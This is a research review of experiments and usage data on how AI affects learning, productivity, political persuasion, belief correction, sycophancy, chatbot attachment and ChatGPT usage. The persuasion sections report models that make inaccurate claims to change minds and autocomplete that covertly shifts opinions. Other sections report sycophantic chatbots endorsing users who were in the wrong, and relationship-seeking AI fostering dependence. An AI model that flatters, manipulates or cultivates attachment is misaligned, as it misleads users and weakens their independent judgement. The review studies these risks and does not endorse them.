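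In the second trial, 61% of the AI group said they had used it mainly to get answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, almost the same as the comparison group, which had no AI and solved 77%. People who had AI available but said they had not used it solved 89%, although they had practised under nearly the same conditions as the comparison group. People who choose to avoid AI therefore probably differ from others in skill or motivation. People who choose hints may differ too, so their score does not establish that hints are safe. The pretest found no significant differences between the groups, but it had only three easy problems and could easily have missed them.

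### Why the results have opposite signs

Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, reviewed these trials together with others that had found gains. For example, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 students a supervised test without AI. Those with earlier access to an AI assistant scored 0.27 SD higher, and most of the gain remained a week later. In a trial by Kumar and colleagues (2026), 968 adults practised empathetic communication while an AI assessed and guided them, and they improved by 0.98 SD on most measures.

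| Trial | Help from AI | Comparison | Effect on unaided performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Base | Answers on request | Textbook and notes | About −0.2 SD |
| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Tutor | Hints | Textbook and notes | None detected |
| Shen and Tamkin | Code or explanations on request | Same tasks without AI | −0.74 SD |
| Liu and colleagues, second trial | Answers on request | Same problems without AI | −0.20 SD |
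| De Simone and colleagues | Supervised tutoring after school | No extra sessions | +0.31 SD |
| Contractor and Reyes | An assistant to use freely | No assistant | +0.27 SD |

All of these trials tested participants without AI, so this cannot explain why some effects are positive and others negative. It does help explain why the results look worse than those in many summaries of research on ChatGPT in education. Fan cites a pooled analysis that found an average performance gain of 0.7 SD. Reviews that separate kinds of outcome describe a short-term boost but uncertain lasting benefits. A newer analysis of mathematics education found an average gain of 0.42 SD, but also strong signs that researchers had published favourable results more often than unfavourable ones.

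A better explanation for the opposite effects is whether AI replaces the learner's practice or adds teaching. In the Turkish and programming trials, people without AI learned by working through the same problems themselves. GPT Base and the coding assistant let people skip that work. In Nigeria, students with AI got hours of English practice that the others did not. In Kumar's trial, people still did all the practising, and the AI coached them.

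This fits the older psychological finding of desirable difficulties: recalling facts, noticing mistakes and correcting them make practice feel harder but often make the learning last longer. An assistant that takes over these steps may therefore make an exercise more pleasant but less useful. But more effort is not always better. In a term-long trial with 329 students, Alsaiari and colleagues (2026) compared feedback that told students how to improve their work with questions that only prompted them to reflect. Students who received direct advice had roughly three times the odds of revising their work, apparently because beginners often did not know how to act on the questions. Combining the two kinds of feedback led to the most revision.

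The evidence for this explanation is suggestive but incomplete. Fan points out that experimenters have randomly assigned the kind of help people get, but none of these trials randomly assigned how people used it. A person can copy a hint without thinking or check a finished answer line by line. In all the comparisons between people who asked for explanations and people who asked for answers, including those in Contractor and Reyes' trial, participants chose which to ask for.

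Experience matters too, but its effect depends on the task. Most of the programmers in Shen and Tamkin's trial were experienced, many with seven or more years of coding, but they were beginners with Trio. The AI users scored lower on average at every level of general experience. The people whom AI helps most to produce good work are often the ones who still need to learn how to do it themselves. An expert who already knows a library has less to lose by having AI write routine code, at least at first. Whether experts lose existing skills is a separate question from whether beginners acquire them, and the best evidence on it comes from practising doctors.

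### How fast people think they are

Experienced programmers can badly misjudge how AI affects their speed. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), 16 developers submitted 246 real tasks from projects they knew well, and researchers at the non-profit METR randomly allowed or prohibited AI on each task. The developers expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards believed it had reduced it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, though the data were consistent with anything from 2% to 39% longer.

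The slowdown was measured with these particular developers using the tools of early 2025. In August 2025, METR (2026) began a second trial with more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of them from the original group. With AI, the returning developers took an estimated 18% less time (range 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took an estimated 4% less (range 15% less to 9% more). A slight slowdown therefore remains possible for both groups.

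The true gain was probably larger, because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of them withheld some tasks from the trial to avoid the risk of having to do them by hand. One reported avoiding tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours alone. Another completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made it easier to refuse. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken. METR concluded that AI probably sped up developers by early 2026, but that its data were very weak evidence of how much.

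People's own estimates are much higher. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI tools. Median estimates of the change in the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group the researchers examined, possibly because they knew about the earlier gap between perceived and measured speed. Respondents may well have gained a great deal since 2025, but given the first trial's results, self-reported speedups need to be checked against measured times.

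METR's trials measured only assisted performance. A developer who refuses to work without AI may have lost the ability to do so, or may find it slow and tedious. To find out which, researchers would have to test the developer's unaided skill, ideally before and after a long period of using AI.

Self-assessment is sometimes accurate. In the programming-library trial, people who had worked without AI reported learning more than the AI users did, and they also scored higher on the quiz. They had struggled with errors and may have noticed that they were learning. The Turkish pupils had less evidence of how much they were learning, because the chatbot made their practice go smoothly.

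### Essays and brain recordings

Public discussion of AI and thinking has often centred on a study with much weaker evidence, *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 54 people wrote essays with ChatGPT, a search engine or no tool while electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity. Over three sessions, the ChatGPT users showed the weakest connectivity, a measure of how closely activity in different parts of the brain is related. They also felt the least ownership of their essays.

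In a fourth session, the people who had used ChatGPT wrote without it, while those who had written unaided used it for the first time. The former ChatGPT users remained less engaged than people who had written unaided before. Kosmyna and colleagues called this "cognitive debt", meaning that people save effort now but lose ability later. Software researchers also use the term for a team's loss of shared understanding of its own code, as *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) explains.

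Only 18 people took part in the fourth session, split between the two kinds of switch. The ChatGPT users were writing alone for the first time in the study, whereas the people they were compared with had already practised three times, so lack of practice could explain at least part of the difference. Weaker connectivity during a task also doesn't necessarily mean a loss of skill, as it may occur because copying and editing text takes less work than composing it.

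In *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) criticised the study's small sample, analysis of brain recordings and inconsistent reporting of results, and argued for a more cautious interpretation. Kosmyna told Scientific American that the study could not show whether habitual chatbot use changes how people think in the long term. The trials that tested pupils and programmers directly are much better evidence of effects on skill.

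### Better stories, but more alike

AI can also reduce the variety of what people produce, even when each person does better. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) had nearly 300 people write very short stories. Some wrote alone, while others could see one or several ideas from a language model. Readers who did not know how the stories had been written rated those with AI ideas as more creative, better written and more enjoyable, and the improvement was greatest for less creative writers. But the AI-assisted stories were also more similar to one another than the stories people wrote alone.

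The study measured stories people wrote with AI help, so it does not show whether they would later write less varied stories alone. It also used one model and a narrow task. But the newer experiments by Nguyen and colleagues used eight creative tasks and generally had the same result. Variety fell most when people copied the AI's answer.

As with learning, the effect depends on how much of the work people hand over to AI. But while pupils who let a chatbot do their exercises may fail an exam, a writer who uses the same idea as everyone else may still write a better story and never see the similar ones that others wrote.

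### Longer trials and their limits

Many of the trials tested people within an hour or so of using AI, but a few tested them later. Fan describes a trial by Barcaui (2025) in which 120 students studied either with unrestricted access to a chatbot or by traditional means. In a surprise test 45 days later, the chatbot users scored 11 percentage points lower. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging results from building AI into mathematics software that requires students to master one skill before moving on. The students did slightly better on a delayed test, mainly on material they had practised, but the gain was only marginally significant.

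Of these trials, one in Taipei followed people for the longest continuous period. High school students at ten schools took a five-month Python course with an AI tutor that would not give them answers directly. For half of them, an algorithm chose each practice problem based on how they were doing, while the others followed a fixed sequence from easy to hard. Personalised practice raised final exam scores by 0.15 SD, according to the Mack Institute's *Hamsa Bastani and Angel Tsai-Hsuan Chung On More Effective Classroom AI*. By some estimates this equals six to nine months of extra learning, longer than the course itself, but Bastani cautioned that the conversion is imprecise. The trial shows that a small change in design can matter over several months. But because every student had the AI tutor, it cannot show whether they learned more or less than they would have without AI.

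*Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a pooled analysis of university studies, found no significant difference in results between shorter and longer courses of AI use, or between older and newer models. This is only weak evidence that effects stay constant, because studies of different lengths also differ in their students, subjects and tests. Comparing them cannot show what happens to the same people as they keep using AI. Such differences are also harder to detect in small studies. In another review cited by Fan, only 21% of 56 studies met a minimum standard for number of participants.

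The models raise a similar problem. Several of the best-known trials used GPT-4 or GPT-4o, and Liu and colleagues used GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. Better models are more tempting to rely on. They also make fewer mistakes, so students who rely on them should get higher marks for assisted work. AI companies have introduced learning modes that give hints instead of answers, but by mid-2026 Fan had found no published evaluation of whether any of them improved learning. Students can also switch these modes off, which the pupils who used GPT Tutor could not do.

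Effects over years could be larger or smaller than those in short trials. A slight loss of practice might accumulate if each new topic builds on the last, as algebra builds on fractions. But students who fail an exam may change how they use AI, and teachers may set more work in class. The problem seems to have occurred outside experiments too. Fan reports that Rismanchian and colleagues, using records from an online learning platform, found that after ChatGPT's release students spent less time on problems that AI could easily solve and did worse on supervised tests. However, this was not a randomised trial, and other things changed for students in the same years.

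We also learn little from random assignment about how AI affects people who don't use it themselves. FutureEd reports that Alp Sungu, who also worked on the mathematics trial, led a 2025 trial with 193 teachers and more than 2,800 pupils in Turkey. Sungu thinks some teachers use AI to generate homework and lesson plans with very little input of their own, and that the quality suffers. Their pupils could then learn less, even if they never use a chatbot. If most people in a profession use AI, a beginner may also have fewer colleagues to learn from.

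Trials have produced the least evidence about people who never learned a skill without AI. The Turkish pupils had years of mathematics lessons before ChatGPT existed, and every programmer in Shen and Tamkin's trial had at least a year's experience of Python. Both groups could use what they already knew when the AI was taken away. Liu and colleagues cite doctors who use the term "never-skilling" for trainees who rely on AI from the start and never develop the skill. A child who started school when ChatGPT came out is only about ten, and no experimenter could ethically assign some children to grow up with AI and others without it.

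## Experiments on belief, judgement and attachment

To keep effective control of AI, people need independent judgement as well as skill. Trials of how AI affects judgement are harder to interpret than tests of skill, because a change of mind may be a good thing, as when someone reconsiders after learning a new fact. Researchers therefore need to measure how much people's views changed and how long the change lasted, and also check whether the AI's claims were accurate and whether people knew it was trying to influence them.

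In most persuasion trials, people rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation. An effect of 5 points means that people the AI tried to persuade ended up, on average, 5 points closer to its position than a comparison group did.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, reports the largest of these trials. Nearly 77,000 British adults talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. The average persuasive effect was 9.4 points. Hackenburg and colleagues varied the models, their training and their instructions to find out what made the conversations more persuasive.

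| Change | Extra persuasion |
|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 points |
| Instructions to give facts and evidence, instead of only to be persuasive | 2.3 points |
| A second model that picks the most persuasive of several draft replies (tested on open models) | 2.3 points |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 points |
| Arguments tailored to the user | 0.4 points |

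Tailoring mattered least, although many people had feared that AI would persuade by studying each voter's weaknesses. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found no clear persuasive advantage for customised messages over a generic one, or for interactive messages. The two results on interaction conflict, possibly because a sample of 77,000 can reveal a 3-point difference that a smaller one would not.

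The second model in the table was trained on about 56,000 earlier conversations to identify which replies tended to change minds. Using it raised a small open model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, making the small model at least as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o. A group with little money could therefore build a persuasive chatbot without using a large company's model or facing its safeguards.

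Accuracy usually fell as persuasiveness rose. Hackenburg and colleagues used a language model to check more than 466,000 claims, and it rated 81% of them accurate. They tested its ratings against those of professional fact-checkers. When the researchers told a newer version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts, the share of its claims rated accurate fell from 78% to 62%. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, or 26.5 points if they had disagreed at the start. This combination made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and 30% of them were inaccurate.

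The false claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. One model with explicit instructions to make things up was no more persuasive than the same model without them. The errors look more like a by-product of producing many claims quickly. If so, an AI with enough true material might persuade just as well, and developers could improve accuracy without making the AI less persuasive.

### Votes, petitions and donations

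Before the 2024 American presidential election, Lin and colleagues (2025) had more than 2,300 people exchange three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, in a trial published in *Nature*. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that support for the chatbot's candidate rose by about 2 to 3 points, more than the average political advertisement achieves. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris after roughly six minutes.

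In the Massachusetts experiment, which was about a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, the effect was at least 10 points. People had probably thought much less about psychedelics than about Trump. Lin and colleagues ran similar experiments in Canada and Poland. In every country, the chatbots that supported right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims, even though all the chatbots had instructions to be factual. Nature Asia (2025) reports that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. Participants rated their preferences afterwards, and these ratings may differ from how they would vote.

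The difference between ratings and actions matters. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A signature counted only if the person went to a separate website and entered their name and email address. Compared with a neutral chat, a persuasive conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

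The version of the AI that gave facts changed opinions most but increased petition signing least, by 16.2 points. A version that mixed techniques, such as asking people to plan when they would act, increased it by 23.7 points. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, whereas signatures came mainly from people who already did. An AI could therefore affect an election by getting one side's supporters to act, without changing anybody's mind. However, signing a petition takes a minute, and these people were being paid to take part in a study.

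### AI against skilled human persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled and motivated human persuaders. They included the best performers from a tournament of 1,154 people, 56 elite debaters (four of them world champions) and professional canvassers who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The best in each group could win up to £1,000. The people they tried to persuade did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

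Ordinary people moved their partners' views by 4.7 points, canvassers by 6.9, tournament winners by 7.2 and debaters by 8.3. AI beat every group, by 4.6 to 8.2 points. Debaters then spent eight hours with a tool that showed them what the AI would have written in their place. Their effect rose to 9.7 points, but the improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

Speed explains much of the AI's lead. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to a debater's length and pace, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than the coached debaters. The advantage may therefore shrink in spoken conversation, where the AI would have to talk at a pace people can follow. It may also shrink against a friend or doctor whom the listener already trusts, since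 all the persuaders in the trial were strangers.

People were poor at noticing falsehoods. They were barely more likely to feel lied to when a larger share of a persuader's claims was inaccurate (the correlation was 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match). This threatens effective control more directly than the size of the shift does, because people who cannot tell good evidence from bad have to rely on whoever built the AI to keep it honest.

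Earlier work found no such advantage for AI. In two experiments with 10,417 people, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, 2025) found chatbots about as persuasive as videos, including real campaign advertisements. Their chatbots used older models and were told to listen, build rapport and show compassion. In the *Science* trial, telling the model to use a similar style, borrowed from door-to-door canvassing, worked less well than simply telling it to be persuasive, so the prompts may explain part of the disagreement.

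### Correcting false beliefs

The same abilities can help people give up mistaken beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory to describe it and give their evidence. GPT-4 Turbo then responded to that evidence in three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by 20% on average, and the change had not faded two months later. Many psychologists had thought that facts could not change such beliefs because they met psychological needs, so the result was surprising.

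Boissin and colleagues (2025) found that AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories even when the researchers presented it as a human expert, so people were not simply deferring to a machine. Costello and colleagues (2026) reported that language models can also convince people to believe conspiracy theories. The method's benefits therefore depend on what the operator tells the AI to argue.

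AI help with fact-checking has had mixed results. DeVerna and colleagues (2024) showed people political headlines with a verdict from ChatGPT. ChatGPT identified about 90% of the false headlines, yet people became no better overall at telling true from false. They believed true headlines less when the verdict was wrongly "false", and believed false headlines more when the verdict was "unsure". Newer models make fewer such mistakes, but people may still misread an "unsure" verdict. Results are better when people ask their own questions. Luettgau and colleagues (2026) found that conversation with AI increased political knowledge as effectively as searching the internet.

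### Helping people to disagree

AI can also mediate by looking for a position that several people can accept, rather than arguing for its own. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler et al., 2024) describes an AI mediator for small groups discussing British political questions. Each member wrote an opinion privately, and the AI drafted statements that it predicted the whole group would support. Members ranked and criticised the drafts, and the AI revised the top-ranked one. Across experiments with 5,734 people, participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators and found them clearer and less biased. Groups were less divided afterwards, and the revised statements gave weight to the minority's criticisms.

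Of these trials, this one comes closest to the Edmonton group's hope that AI could strengthen self-government. The participants still formed the opinions and chose the statement. But the mediator worked from what people said without checking whether it was true, so a group could agree on a mistake. Agreement on a paragraph of text also does not show that neighbours would settle a real dispute, such as one over a housing development, where some could lose money.

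Newer work suggests that small design choices matter. In *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), people who defended their own side while an AI presented the counterarguments immediately felt more empathy for their opponents. People who had to argue the other side themselves may have gained more understanding later. This second finding is tentative, because too few people returned for the follow-up to compare them reliably with people who had no AI. It resembles the results on learning, where practice was easier when an AI did the work, but the benefits of working alone seemed to last longer.

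### How long the effects last

Several of the persuasion trials questioned people again weeks or months later.

| Trial | Time since the conversation | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, policy issues | One month | 36% to 42% |
| Lin and colleagues, presidential candidates | One month | About a third |
| Chen and colleagues, immigration | Five weeks | About 38% (13 points to 5) |
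| Costello and colleagues, conspiracy theories | Two months | All |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, contest with human persuaders | 5 to 10 months | About 15% (12.9 points to 1.9) |

Three of these trials found that roughly a third or more of a political effect remained after a month, so people were probably not just being polite to the researchers. The longest follow-up, in September 2026, reached about two thirds of the original participants. By then the effect of human persuaders was too small to detect. Immediately after talking to an AI about Save the Children, people had donated 21 pence more of a £1 bonus than the comparison group, and those who talked to a canvasser had donated about 7 pence more. At the follow-up four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on a new donation.

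Changes in conspiracy beliefs may last longer because these beliefs concern facts, and someone who has seen why a piece of evidence fails has less reason to return to it. Views on immigration or taxes depend partly on values, and people keep hearing arguments from the other side. No trial has tested this explanation directly.

### Influence that people do not notice

People in all these conversations could tell that they were being given an argument, but a writing assistant can influence people while they think they are expressing themselves. In an early experiment, Maurice Jakesch asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) reports that those whose assistant favoured one side were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with that side. They were also more likely to hold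 that opinion afterwards.

Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026) followed this up in two experiments with 2,582 people, as beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?* reports. Participants wrote about issues such as the death penalty and voting rights for people with criminal convictions while an autocomplete tool offered biased suggestions. In a survey afterwards, their views had moved towards the tool's position. According to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, the shift was about half a point on a scale from 1 to 5, even among people who did not accept the suggested text. That is equivalent to about 12.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The scales and subjects differ too much for a strict comparison, but the effect is in the same range as for an AI that argues openly.

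Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that most people who wrote with biased AI suggestions thought the suggestions reasonable and did not realise that their own views had changed. Warning them about the bias before or after they wrote did not prevent the shift, and the suggestions influenced them more than pre-written arguments did. One likely reason is that people tend to believe what they have written themselves.

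Warnings worked better against a chatbot that argued for one side of a political issue. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told some of 3,208 Americans that AI can be instructed to persuade and may present only one side of an issue. They estimated that this warning reduced the change in people's views by 48%. Telling people which side the AI would take added no detectable protection, and the warning did not significantly reduce their trust in AI generally.

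The warning reduced the average shift of 8.4 points by about 2 points, which is closer to a quarter than to 48%. The two figures probably differ because some topics moved people far more than others, and a one-point reduction is a large percentage of a small shift. Either way, a warning only a few sentences long gave useful protection. Orchinik and Rand did not test whether people would still heed a warning they had seen every day for a year, or whether the warning would also make them resist an AI that was right.

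The contrast between the two results suggests that a warning helps when people can recognise when to apply it. Every message in a debate is an attempt to persuade, whereas there may be no clear moment to apply a warning while writing an email with an assistant's help. But the studies used different warnings, issues and models, so somebody would have to test the same warning in both settings to be sure.

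### Advice that flatters

Ordinary chatbots tend to agree with their users even when no campaigner has instructed them to. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) began by testing 11 models on requests for personal advice. The models endorsed what users had done about 50% more often than human advisers did. Some of the test cases came from an online forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. When forum users had judged that the writer did behave badly, the models still took the writer's side 51% of the time.

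Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments to measure the effects on people. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in one of these quarrels and read a reply that either supported them or did not. In the second, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic AI.

| Effect of the sycophantic AI, on a scale from 1 to 7 | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
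|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.04 (62%) | +1.04 (25%) |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.45 (28%) | −0.49 (10%) |

The smaller effects in the second column are the better guide to real life, because people knew their own quarrels and had a stake in them. These effects are still substantial for one short conversation. The sycophantic AI also mentioned the other person less often, which may partly explain the effects, since it is easier to refuse to apologise when nobody brings up how the other person felt.

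Participants in both experiments rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted the sycophantic AI more and were more willing to use it again. This gives companies a commercial reason to leave some flattery in. Developers also use user ratings in training, which can make models more sycophantic.

Both groups talked to an AI, so the experiments show that a flattering adviser is worse than a franker one. They did not test whether it is worse than having no adviser or than talking to a loyal friend, and friends take sides too. In real conflicts, the researchers heard only one account, so some of the people whom the AI supported may have been right. Cheng and colleagues recorded people's intentions immediately afterwards, but not whether fewer of them apologised in the following weeks. The petition trials are a reason not to assume that intentions and actions change together.

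### Weeks with a chatbot

Attachment takes longer to form than an opinion, so studying it requires longer trials. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang and colleagues followed 981 people who exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot over four weeks, or about 11 per person per day. The researchers randomly assigned people to type or use one of two voices, and to discuss personal subjects, impersonal ones or anything they liked. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

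The clearest pattern was that people who spent more time with the chatbot each day tended to be lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable by the end of the experiment. The voices at first seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, but this advantage faded among heavy users. Personal conversations were associated with slightly more loneliness but less dependence than open-ended ones.

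Fang and colleagues randomly assigned the type of chatbot, but participants decided how long to use it, so lonely people may have used it more. Because the trial had no group without a chatbot, it also cannot show whether four weeks of use made the average person lonelier. To separate cause from effect, researchers would have to randomly assign different amounts of use, and participants would have to keep to them.

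In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk and colleagues (2025) later varied the AI's behaviour more precisely, by adjusting how strongly a model sought a relationship with its user. They studied about 3,500 people in experiments lasting up to a month. People enjoyed the relationship-seeking AI less as the weeks passed, yet became more attached to it and more interested in future AI companionship. A month of use did not detectably improve their psychological or social well-being. Because people were randomly assigned to different AIs, this is better evidence than Fang's that a product's design can create attachment.

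*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2025) found that talking to a companion chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and that the benefit recurred over a week of use. This can be consistent with the month-long result, since a conversation may make someone less lonely for an evening without helping them make friends. That relief may still matter a good deal to a housebound person. The trials were too short to show whether people gradually replace friends with chatbots. They also recruited volunteers, whereas the people most at risk, including those who have reportedly developed delusions while using chatbots, might be unsuitable for a trial or unwilling to join one.

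### From a conversation to an electorate

A laboratory effect on individuals says little about a country until somebody estimates how many people the AI reaches and how much of the effect lasts. Suppose that a conversation moves people by 5 points, that 10% of voters have one, and that 40% of the shift survives until election day. The average change across the whole electorate is then

5 × 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.2 points.

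If 5 points means that 5 in every 100 people change their vote, and a million people in an electorate of 10 million talk to the AI, then 50,000 change their minds and 20,000 still hold the new view when they vote. If all 20,000 switch from one main candidate to the other, the gap between the candidates changes by 40,000 votes, or 0.4 percentage points, which would decide only a very close election. If the 5 points are on a scale of agreement, far fewer votes could change, because someone who moves from 20 to 25 still disagrees.

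Reaching 10% of voters would be difficult for a campaign. Chen and colleagues advertised a political chatbot on Meta's platforms and offered people $1 to talk to it. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement, fewer than 1% had a conversation in which they wrote at least two messages. If each of those conversations had the 5-point effect that remained after five weeks, the average effect across everyone who saw the advertisement would be about 0.04 points. People in the persuasion trials were paid, and many talked for 9 to 14 minutes, but few voters would talk to a campaign's chatbot for that long without being paid.

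Chen and colleagues estimated that a chatbot would cost $48 to $74 per vote gained, compared with $100 for video advertisements. This comparison heavily favours the chatbot because they assumed that it would be as effective in real life as in the experiment, but that advertisements would keep only 1% of their effect, the lowest figure that any of 12 experts gave. With the experts' median of 14%, advertisements would cost about $7 per vote.

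The calculation also assumes a single conversation. Suppose instead that people have one every month, that each adds 5 points, and that 40% of the accumulated shift survives to the next month. The shift just before each new conversation would level off at about 3.3 points instead of 2, and the effect on the electorate would be 0.33 points. It could be larger, since the ten-month follow-up suggests that what survives the first month fades more slowly afterwards. It could also be smaller if people tire of hearing the same case. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) is a set of conversations that may help to show which is right. In it, 770 Italians each talked to the same AI about the same subject once a week for four weeks. But 2,644 people had registered, so those who stayed were probably unusually patient or interested, and there was no comparison group that didn't talk to an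 AI.

A widely used chatbot already has an audience. If 60% of voters consulted the same one and it unintentionally moved them by just 1 point, with 40% of the shift lasting, the result would be 0.24 points, more than the campaign achieved with an effect five times as strong. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues more generally that the number of people who see a message varies far more than its power to persuade. The same concern applies to autocomplete, and Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* raises the possibility that one biased model could sway a whole population. The persuasion trials provide the least evidence about this unintended influence, because in nearly all of them the AI was told what to argue.

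Finally, other people are trying to persuade the same voters. If a rival campaign had an equally good chatbot and equal reach, the average effect would be zero, although a fifth of voters might have heard only one side if the two campaigns reached different people. If the rival reached only 7% of voters, the first campaign's advantage would fall from 0.2 points to 0.06. Even if every campaign had equal access to the same model, its developer could tilt the contest by deciding which positions the model will argue for, as Hackenburg and colleagues point out.

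## Records of how people use deployed AI systems

Records of ordinary use show what people do with AI for their own reasons, whereas in most trials of persuasion and attachment, researchers recruited volunteers and asked them to talk to an AI. These records include company logs, web traffic, published writing and court cases, and each type leaves out different people and events.

### What people ask ChatGPT for

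OpenAI's logs provide the fullest picture of chatbot use. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 and took one message from each. No researcher read the messages. Software removed personal details, and language models then sorted the messages by topic and purpose. The sample covered only logged-in adults on personal plans and excluded deleted conversations, banned accounts and users who had opted out of having their messages used to train OpenAI's models.

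In June 2025, people sent ChatGPT 2.6 billion messages a day, nearly six times as many as a year earlier. Work-related messages more than tripled, from 213 million a day to 716 million, but fell from 47% of the total to 27%. Nearly 80% of use was for practical guidance, information or writing. About 10% of messages asked for tutoring or teaching, so the trials with pupils concern a common use. About two thirds of writing requests asked ChatGPT to edit, translate or otherwise change text the user had supplied.

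Only 1.9% of messages were about relationships and personal reflection, though at 2.6 billion messages a day that is still about 50 million. Another 0.4% were games or role play. An earlier ranking by Zao-Sanders put therapy and companionship first, but it was based on online posts and articles, and people are more likely to write about a chatbot that comforted them than one that helped them with a spreadsheet.

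OpenAI updated these figures in October 2026, using a million messages a month. Rijo (2026) examined the files in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*.

| Share of personal ChatGPT messages | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Practical guidance | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Seeking information | 16.7% | 20.2% |
| Programming, mathematics and data analysis | 13.5% | 4.6% |
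| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| Anything related to work | 51.6% | 32.2% |

Technical requests may have fallen because some programmers moved to a product that the data do not cover, so the fall does not show that people program less with AI. The data exclude business accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) acknowledges that the data probably underrepresent business and technical use.

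The two sets of figures also disagree. In the 2025 paper, information-seeking rose from 14% to 24% of use in about a year. In the new data it rose only from 16.7% to 18.3% over the same months, although OpenAI classified messages with the same instructions, as Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Data* (2026) points out. One possible reason is the sampling, since taking one message from each conversation can give short exchanges, such as looking up a fact, more weight than taking messages at random. Changes of a few percentage points are therefore hard to interpret unless the method stays the same.

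People also use ChatGPT more as they get used to it. Six months after signing up, they sent 50% more messages a day and had tried twice as many kinds of task, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). Some of them may have become dependent, as happened in the month-long trials of relationship-seeking AI, while others may have found more uses for it. The product also improved during those months, and we can't tell from message counts how much each of these contributed to the increase.

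### Conversations that could weaken judgement

Topic labels say nothing about whether a conversation was good for the user. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, tried to find out by examining 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025 on Claude.ai, the app for Anthropic's chatbot Claude. They looked for three ways in which a conversation might leave someone less able to judge and act independently:

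- reality distortion, in which the user may come to believe something false;
- value judgement distortion, in which the user leaves moral judgements to the AI;
- action distortion, in which the user leaves personal decisions, or the actions that follow from them, to the AI.

One Claude model discarded clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a more capable one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". Failing to correct a mistaken statistic counts as mild reality distortion, while confirming a user's belief in a government plot counts as severe. For users' actions, asking the AI "should I send this now?" is mild, and handing it many decisions in several parts of life is severe.

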